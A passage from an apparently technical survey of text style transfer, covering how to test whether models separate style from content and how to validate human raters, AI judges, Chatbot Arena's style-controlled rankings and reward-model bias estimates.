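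1 + a log₂ a + (1 − a) log₂(1 − a) bits

of the 1 bit available. An accuracy of 85.2% means at least 0.39 bits and an accuracy of 56.0% at least 0.01, so the two experiments found leaks of very different sizes. A small average can still be bad news for individuals. Elazar and Goldberg repeated the race experiment ten times from different random starts. For 946 tweets, roughly a tenth of the set, at least nine of the ten attackers gave the same answer, and 776 of those answers were correct. That is 82%, against 56% overall. The tweets that attackers consistently got right contained rarer words, perhaps because the encoder had seen too few examples of those words to learn to hide them.

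The discriminator's loss also gives only a lower bound on the mutual information, up to a constant, as Colombo and colleagues showed in 2021. Adversarial training therefore reduces this lower bound but can leave the mutual information itself unchanged. Certifying that a code is separated requires an upper bound. Colombo and colleagues derived one, but computing it requires training another network to estimate a ratio of probabilities, and the result may no longer be a true bound when that estimate is used.

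Colombo, Staerman and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Disentangled Textual Representations via Statistical Measures of Similarity*, avoid the extra network by comparing the codes of the two groups directly. One of their measures is the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD = E[k(z₀, z₀′)] + E[k(z₁, z₁′)] − 2E[k(z₀, z₁)]

Here z₀ and z₀′ are codes of texts in one style, z₁ and z₁′ are codes of texts in the other, and k is near 1 for two similar codes and near 0 for two distant ones. If the styles are perfectly mixed, codes are as similar across styles as within them and the sum is zero. The sum was proposed for training, but it also works as a test. Recomputing it many times with shuffled style labels shows how large a value chance would produce.

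### When readable style does no harm

Subramanian and colleagues supported their case for overwriting the old style by comparing their back-translation model with an adversarial one. On full-length restaurant reviews, their model reached 87.4% accuracy on the requested sentiment and scored 54.5 out of 100 for word overlap with the source. The adversarial model reached 85.5% accuracy and scored 31.3 for overlap.

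That comparison favors the entangled model, because the adversarial one also lacked back-translation and attention. A fairer test is to add a discriminator to the full model. On the long reviews, this lowered overlap by nine points and gained nothing. On a smaller set of short reviews, it made little difference: accuracy fell from 80% to 78%, and overlap with human rewrites fell from 25.8 to 25.1. There is good evidence that removing style from the code is unnecessary, but weaker evidence that it does damage.

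A probe may detect the old style in the code even if the decoder doesn't use it, so a successful probe is not evidence that output control has failed. To find out whether the decoder uses the old style, the tester has to change the code and see what happens to the text.

### Swapping the codes of two texts

If a model has a content code and a style code, a tester can encode two texts and decode all four combinations of their content and style codes.

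| | Style code of A | Style code of B |
|---|---|---|
| Content code of A | A again | A's content in B's style |
| Content code of B | B's content in A's style | B again |

The usual checks for content and style then apply to each output. The two unswapped combinations are controls, since a decoder that can't reproduce A from A's own codes will also garble the swaps. If swapping the style codes changes nothing, the decoder isn't using them. If facts from B appear in the output generated from A's content code and B's style code, the style code carries content and the decoder is using that content.

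Wibisono and Wang tried swapping style codes on 20,000 news headlines, but the swap did not preserve content. When they gave "West Australians boast about their abundance of lettuce" the style code of a headline about Vietnam lifting travel restrictions, the output was "Australia unleashes savagery on outdoor vegetarians." Their training examples had treated headlines with the same grammatical structure as having the same style, and they conclude that the style code mostly captured grammar. Only the swap revealed the problem, because the model could reconstruct ordinary headlines well.

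The swaps worked better on short restaurant reviews written by a language model, where sentiment counted as content. One review praises the Kung Pao Chicken at Ming's Oriental Bistro. When it was given the style code of a complaint about gross soup at a noodle house, the rewrite stayed positive, ending "it is delicious", but the restaurant became "Oriental's Jiang Bistro". With the style code of a complaint about salty chicken, the praise disappeared and the dish "has excessively salted". Over ten reviews and a hundred target styles, the rewrites usually kept the original sentiment, but that average would not show errors like the renamed restaurant.

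Some swaps fail because the combination makes no sense, as when a style built on contrasts with "but" is paired with a list of purely favourable facts. Wibisono and Wang use a score to help spot such cases. They pair content codes with style codes from other texts and measure how far each pair lies from the nearest pair that belongs to a real text. A large distance means that the decoder would have to work from a combination unlike any in its training data.

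Swapping parts between two networks can also locate a leak. Elazar and Goldberg took one encoder that leaked race and one that leaked less, and exchanged their input word vectors. An attacker scored 59.3% with the leakier word vectors and the less leaky network, and 67.8% with the reverse combination, so most of the leak came from the way the network combined the words.

### Style directions in large language models

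Researchers look for directions in a large language model's activations because the model has no separate style code to swap. They usually rely on the linear representation hypothesis, which *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) describes as the idea that networks can encode high-level concepts and behaviours as directions in activation space.

In *Sampling Reveals Style*, Mallavarapu and Gu (2026) looked for such directions without style labels. They had a model answer the same prompt 30 times with some randomness and averaged the activations over each answer. They used principal component analysis to find the two directions along which these averages varied most. They then pushed the activations both ways along each direction, and a language model named the difference between the resulting texts, for example "formality". Separately, eight people listed the style controls they wanted for each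 of 20 prompts.

With Qwen3.5-4B, 72.8% of the directions matched something on the people's lists, and human raters judged the labels accurate 75.6% of the time. With DeepSeek-7B-Chat, only 35.3% of the directions matched. When Mallavarapu and Gu analysed embeddings of the finished answers instead of the activations, 38.4% matched, so DeepSeek's activations offered no advantage over the text alone. They attribute this to "structural entanglement", meaning that style in this model varies with the structure of the answer.

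That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The method keeps only the two directions with the most variation, which in DeepSeek concerned structure. A clean style direction could still exist among those it discards. The success with Qwen is also limited, because the raters judged whether the texts fitted the label, not whether the facts changed along with the style.

Tran and colleagues found that the vectors they computed for different aspects of one author's style, such as tone and structure, shared a common component, which they call an authorship backbone. The vectors conflicted in what was left. Each vector is the difference between the author's own sample and a machine's rewrite of it, so the shared component may include whatever distinguishes that person's writing from machine writing in general. Comparing it with the vector for a plain machine paraphrase would help settle this.

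Finding a direction that reliably changes the style doesn't show that style and content are encoded separately, because the activations may also hold style in other directions, and the direction itself may hold content. Removing the direction by projection, as EDITORS does with content directions, tests for both. The tester generates text from the projected activations and checks whether the style is gone and the facts remain. Removing a random direction the same way shows how much damage any removal would do. A newly trained probe on the projected activations shows whether style is still readable elsewhere, and a probe on the removed part shows whether it reveals content.

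None of this guarantees that a suitable direction exists. The survey *When control meets large language models* (2026) notes that there is no formal theory of which outputs steering can reach, and that its success depends on the local geometry of the activations.

### Why unlabelled text is not enough

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that a model cannot discover the separation between style and content on its own, even from a large amount of text, without assumptions about both the model and the data.

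Their theorem applies to data generated from two or more independent hidden numbers, z = (z₁, …, z_d). There are then infinitely many reversible functions f for which every number in f(z) depends on every number in z (in symbols, ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 almost everywhere), yet f(z) has the same distribution as z.

Two dimensions are enough to see why. Let c stand for content and s for style, and let both follow the standard bell curve independently. Plotted on a page, the texts form a round cloud. Now rotate the page by 45 degrees:

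c′ = (c − s)/√2  s′ = (c + s)/√2

The cloud looks the same as before, and c′ and s′ are again independent and follow bell curves. A generator that works with c′ and s′ can rotate them back internally and produce the same texts with the same frequencies. But each of its codes mixes content and style. A text with c = 1 and s = 0 has c′ = 0.71 and s′ = 0.71. Changing only its style, to s = 1, changes both codes, to c′ = 0 and s′ = 1.41. Nothing in the texts shows which pair of codes is right. If the hidden numbers don't follow a bell curve, the proof stretches each one separately until it does, rotates them, and then undoes the stretching.

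The theorem doesn't rule out that a model's built-in assumptions happen to suit the data. To see how often they do, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on images. The random starting point and the settings mattered more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no way to pick out the well-separated models without labels. The journal version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), adds that different scores for separation can pick out different models as separated. One of these scores, the mutual information gap, takes the two parts of a code that reveal the most about a given factor and measures the difference between them as a fraction of the factor's entropy. If the style code holds 1 bit about a two-way style label and the content code holds 0.4 bits, the gap is 0.6.

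Pairs of texts remove the ambiguity in the example. Suppose the tester knows that the texts at (1, 0) and (1, 1) have the same content. The true code gives both texts c = 1, but the rotated code gives them 0.71 and 0, so the tester can reject the rotated code from a single pair.

Style labels are less informative without pairs. For example, a content code could be +1 for expensive restaurants and −1 for cheap ones in informal texts, and the reverse in formal texts. If half the restaurants in each style are expensive, the code is independent of the style, so no probe could read the style from it. But when a user asks for a formal version of an informal review, an expensive restaurant becomes a cheap one. A swap test would catch this. A probe for price trained on both styles together would also reveal the problem, because it would do no better than chance.

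### What the 2026 proofs assume

Two papers from 2026 prove that separation is possible under stated conditions. Wibisono and Wang assume that the training data include pairs with the same content and pairs with the same style. Write h(c, s) for the embedding of a text with content c and style s, and γ_C and γ_S for the encoder's two codes. Training minimises the error in reconstructing the text from the codes, together with

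L_content = E‖γ_C(h(c, s)) − γ_C(h(c, s′))‖²

L_style = E‖γ_S(h(c, s)) − γ_S(h(c′, s))‖²

If L_content is zero, the content code doesn't change when the style does. Likewise, if L_style is zero, the style code doesn't change when the content does. An encoder that outputs only zeros would meet both conditions, so the reconstruction error must also be zero. When all three are zero, the codes are fully separated, and any other encoder that meets these conditions differs only in how it labels the contents and styles.

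Timilsina, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence*, do without pairs. They need only collections of examples sorted by style, such as photographs of dogs and of cats. Earlier proofs for data of this kind assumed that content and style are statistically independent, or that they affect separate features of the output. Timilsina and colleagues assume instead that a small change in content and a small change in style move the output in perpendicular directions:

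J_cᵀ J_s = 0

where J_c and J_s contain the derivatives of the output with respect to content and style. Content and style may then be correlated. If the directions are not quite perpendicular, the content code stays clean but the style code can pick up some content, and the limit on how much rises as the angle moves away from 90 degrees.

Ordinary text violates several of these assumptions. Wibisono and Wang's proof requires content and style to be independent, which fails when two authors favour different subjects. Timilsina and colleagues allow some dependence but still require the same spread of content in every collection, so their conditions also fail when Anna writes about football and Ben writes about tax. A designed corpus can match content across styles. For example, the restaurant descriptions in PersonageNLG express the same lists of facts in all five styles.

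Both proofs also assume that a text, or its embedding, has only one possible combination of content and style. But "That's a brave decision" can be sincere praise in a plain style or criticism in a polite one, and a reader can't tell which from the words alone. The condition about perpendicular directions is also hard to apply to text because words don't change by small amounts. Embeddings do vary smoothly, so the condition could be applied to them, but the angle would then depend on the embedding. Timilsina and colleagues tested their method on images of digits, animals and human faces, and text may behave quite differently.

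Good pairs are also hard to get. Wibisono and Wang had Llama 3.1 8B write the pairs for their headlines, with instructions to preserve the content strictly. In one of their printed examples, Whoopi Goldberg tells "racist fantasy fans" to get a job, but in the rewrite she addresses "Fans of Racist Fantasy". An encoder that reaches zero loss on this pair has learned to give the same content code to racist fans and to fans of racist books, so a person should check a sample of the pairs before anyone relies on the proof.

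## Using human and AI judges

Automatic scores in style transfer get most of their credibility from agreeing with human ratings. Those ratings depend heavily on what the raters see and how the question is worded, so they need as much care as the scores.

### A protocol for human raters

Suppose a company wants to know whether a model can make its emails more formal without changing their content. A reasonable procedure is:

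1. Draw at least 100 emails at random and have every system rewrite the same ones.
2. For content, show raters the source, the rewrite and the note about what must not change. Ask whether the rewrite keeps everything the note protects and adds nothing.
3. For style, show other raters the rewrite without its source and ask how formal it is. Mix in some ordinary formal and informal emails, and don't reveal which style the system was aiming for.
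4. Collect at least three ratings per item for each question.
5. Publish the ratings, the exact questions and a measure of agreement.

Raters don't see the intended style label, because knowing that an email is supposed to be formal may lead them to rate it as formal. Different raters judge style and content, since someone who has just spotted a wrong date may also mark down the style.

Raters can score each output on a scale or choose between two outputs. Briakou, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of Human Evaluation for Style Transfer*, found that scales were far more common and usually had five points. The evidence on which works better is mixed. Some psychological research favours comparisons, but in machine translation a continuous scale produced better agreement than the older five- or seven-point ones. Choosing between two outputs isn't enough to judge content, because both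 may have the facts wrong. Comparisons seem better suited to questions such as which of two emails sounds more like a particular person.

Studies usually use three to five raters per item. If each rater is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right 90% of the time and a majority of five 94%. Adding raters doesn't correct mistakes they all share, such as misreading a vague question. Briakou and colleagues point out that the instructions to raters may be a study's only explicit definition of the style.

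### Measuring agreement

The share of items on which two raters agree can be misleading, because raters who pass nearly everything will agree often by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. In this made-up example, two raters answer one yes-or-no question about content and one about style for each of 100 emails. Each rater says yes equally often.

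| Question | Both yes | Both no | Disagree | pₒ | pₑ | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the content intact? | 80 | 4 | 16 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.24 |
| Is it formal? | 42 | 42 | 16 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

The raters disagree on 16 emails in both cases, but kappa is much lower for content because so few emails fail. A report should therefore give the raw counts too. Fleiss' kappa works for more than two raters, and Krippendorff's alpha also handles rating scales and missing ratings.

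There is little evidence that raters generally agree less on style than on content, even though a rater can check a date against the source, while formality depends on what the rater is used to. Only 20% of the papers in Briakou and colleagues' review reported agreement at all. Agreement on content alone varies widely, from poor for Mir and colleagues' unmasked reviews to good for the items with deliberate errors that Pauli and colleagues used. Agreement probably depends more on the particular style than on whether raters are judging style or content. Most people can tell a complaint from a compliment, but three doctoral students in literature usually failed to pick the intended genre of machine rewrites.

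### What reviews of the field found

Briakou and colleagues reviewed 97 papers, 69 of which used human raters. In 45% of the evaluations it was unclear who the raters were, and in 42% it was unclear how many had rated each item. Only four papers released their ratings.

*A Call for Standardization and Validation of Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (Ostheimer, Nagda and colleagues, 2023) reviews 89 papers from leading conferences and journals. Of the 68 with human evaluations, 67 left out details needed to repeat them, such as the raters' background or the wording of the questionnaire. The evaluations followed 24 different schemes. Only two of the 68 papers found a statistically significant difference between models, mostly because the others didn't test for one.

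The automatic measures were no more consistent. The papers used 35 metrics for content and 23 for style, but researchers had compared only 15 of the content metrics and 14 of the style metrics with human ratings. No paper that used BLEU fully described its settings, which can change the score a lot. Ostheimer and colleagues counted a metric as validated for every task if anyone had validated it for one, so probably even fewer had been validated for the tasks they were used on. Their recommendations include using validated metrics, repeating training runs, testing for significance, and working out beforehand how many human ratings are needed to detect a difference.

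### Which automatic judges tracked people

*Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (Mukherjee, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) compared many metrics and two language models with human ratings. The tasks were reversing sentiment in English, Hindi and Bengali and removing toxic language in English and Hindi. The table gives Pearson correlations with the human ratings for evaluation without reference rewrites.

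| Measure | Sentiment, English | Sentiment, Hindi | Sentiment, Bengali | Toxicity, English | Toxicity, Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style: GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Style: Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | −0.11 | −0.17 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Style: trained classifier | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Content: GPT-4 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Content: BLEURT | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.62 |
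| Content: BLEU | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.45 |

GPT-4 was easily the best judge of style. Llama's ratings on a scale were nearly useless, but its correlation on English sentiment rose to 0.49 when it only had to answer yes or no, so the scale was evidently at least part of the problem.

Mukherjee and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that GPT-4 beat the traditional metrics on content. By Pearson correlation, BLEURT was ahead of GPT-4 in four of the five columns, and a metric that compares sentence structure was slightly ahead in the fifth. When they compared rankings instead, GPT-4 led in four columns. The outputs came from fairly old models, and Pauli and colleagues' results suggest that similarity metrics look better on such outputs than they would on heavier rewrites.

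Masking the style words lowered the correlation between embedding similarity and human ratings in every column, for example from 0.54 to 0.36 on English sentiment. This is evidence against relying on masking, at least when the human raters see unmasked text.

The human ratings of English sentiment must have been quite consistent, because GPT-4's style scores could not have reached a correlation of 0.92 with inconsistent ratings. The lower correlations for content are harder to interpret. GPT-4 may have judged content badly, the raters may have been inconsistent, or too few outputs may have had content errors for a high correlation to appear.

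### Good style can hide bad content

Asking separate questions about style and content helps only if judges can keep the two apart. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji tested this by having crowdworkers, experts and language models compare machine-written answers containing deliberate flaws. The judges tended to favour answers with factual errors over answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

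Rewording also distracted Kaliutau's AI judges from errors, even though the question was only about meaning.

*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment, which roughly means how well a chatbot's behaviour fits what people want from it. This is a warning against using a judge's overall preference to measure substance, but comparing whole models can't isolate the effect of style.

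### The correction on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. Its ratings come from a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each chatbot a strength β and predicts votes from the difference. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the group behind the site added a term for style:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ · z), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ)

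The list z contains the differences between the two answers in length, headings, bold text and lists, and γ contains the weight of each. For length, the difference is

(length_A − length_B) / (length_A + length_B)

which is then normalised. Before that step, answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33. The regression estimates the strengths and the style weights together, so a chatbot no longer gets credit for wins that the model can attribute to these features.

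Length had the largest weight, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If normalising means dividing by the standard deviation, as it usually does, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival wins 56% of the votes when everything else in the model is equal. That advantage is small in a single vote, but the models' scores were close enough for it to change the rankings. After controlling for style, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

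The correction may remove too much, because a longer answer often contains more information, which is content. LMSYS gives the example of a worked explanation, which can make an answer both longer and better. The regression may then treat some of that benefit as a benefit of length. The correction may also remove too little, because it adjusts only for the four features that were counted. A confident tone isn't one of them, so a chatbot that states wrong answers confidently keeps any votes its tone wins.

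*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) added emojis and tone to the regression, using a language model to classify tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but tone had much smaller weights than length in the regression. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because users ask for a harsh tone in requests such as "Roast me". Correcting for tone would partly penalise a chatbot for following such instructions.

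The site is now called Arena. According to its *FAQ*, it still uses the Bradley–Terry model with added features for style control, and counts only votes cast while the chatbots are anonymous towards the rankings. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records two later changes. In August 2025 the ranking for web search went back to the ordinary model by default, because style had different effects there. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons. In these votes it found a bias towards the answer on the left and an advantage for chatbots from the same organisation as the one that wrote the earlier replies, so it added a feature for each. A rival leaderboard, described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025), also corrects for loading time.

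### Rewriting twice

A regression on votes can't prove that style caused them. Proving that requires changing an answer's style, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the verdict changes. But the test requires a generator that can separate style from content, which is the ability the judge is supposed to test. Language models asked to change one property often change others, for example by correcting typos.

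*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to use imperfect rewrites to study reward models, which act as AI judges by scoring a chatbot's answers during training. The method rewrites each text to change a property, then rewrites the result to change it back. It compares the scores of the two rewrites and ignores the original's score.

To test it, they chose a property that shouldn't affect the score, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They then put typos into the reviews that did start with one. These are the scores for one review:

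| Version | Starts with a vowel | Has typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points. The two rewrites have the same score, which correctly suggests that starting with a vowel has no effect. As Reber and colleagues added typos to more of the words, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero, but the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

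Let R(y) be the score of text y, and let Re(y, w) be a rewrite of y with the property (w = 1) or without it (w = 0). The effect for each text is

δ = R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)) if y has the property

δ = R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) if it doesn't

and the estimate is the average of δ over all the texts.

The method gave much smaller estimates of the effect of length on several leading reward models than a plain comparison of long and short answers did. Reber and colleagues suggest that the supposed bias towards long answers may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. Arena's length weight also comes from answers not matched for content, so it may be too high for the same reason. However, human voters could well prefer length more strongly than these models do.

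The proof that the method works assumes that the side effects follow the same distribution in both directions and that they add to the score independently of the property under study. Two of the paper's examples, both meant to change only sentiment, show how much these assumptions matter.

In the first, a chatbot asks what the user means by "task rabbit". The positive rewrite explains that Task Rabbit is a service for finding help with tasks, and the second rewrite keeps the explanation. The single comparison estimates the effect of positive sentiment at 0.031, some of which presumably comes from the explanation. The double comparison estimates it at 0.014, but this is the effect of sentiment in a reply that explains the service. It applies to the chatbot's original question only if the second assumption holds.

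The second example lists what a criminal justice degree is "able to" do, and the negative rewrite changes "able to" to "unable to". The score drops from 0.107 to 0.039, then returns to 0.109 when the sentiment is changed back. Both comparisons give an effect of about 0.07, but the negative rewrite also changes what the text claims. Rewriting twice can't remove this side effect because it occurs in only one direction.

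The same method could test whether a judge's content score depends on formality, but rewriting can lose facts. Suppose each rewrite loses facts worth one point, and formality itself has no effect. The second rewrite then scores one point below the first, so δ is −1 for texts that start formal and +1 for texts that start informal. The average is correctly zero if there are equal numbers of both, but if all the originals are formal, the tester would wrongly conclude that formality lowers the judge's score.

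### Checking an AI judge before using it

The tester should first check a judge of content on planted errors. The tester takes rewrites that people have approved, changes one protected fact in half of them, and counts how many errors the judge catches and how many good rewrites it rejects. The tester should measure both rates separately for each style. If the judge catches 90% of the errors in plain emails but only 60% in elegant ones, a system can improve its content score by writing elegantly.

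A judge comparing two candidates should see every pair in both orders. If its choice changes with the order, it has shown no real preference, so the tester can count that pair as a tie. The share of such pairs shows how much the results depend on position.

Using a judge from a different model family than the generator is also sensible, since related models may share habits and blind spots. But such a judge isn't necessarily strict. In Kaliutau's experiment, DeepSeek approved nearly as many of Gemma's faulty rewrites as Gemma did.

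Finally, the judge needs calibrating on items that people have rated. Suppose it passes 95% of the rewrites that people consider faithful and 30% of those they consider unfaithful. If it passes a share q of the outputs in the full test, the share that people would pass is roughly

(q − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30)

A reported pass rate of 69% then becomes 60%. The rated items should be as difficult as the real test, because a judge can do well on easy items and much worse on hard ones, as GPT-4.1 did when judging personal style. They should also include outputs from every system. If the judge passes 30% of one system's unfaithful rewrites but only 10% of another's, using one correction for both will favour the first.
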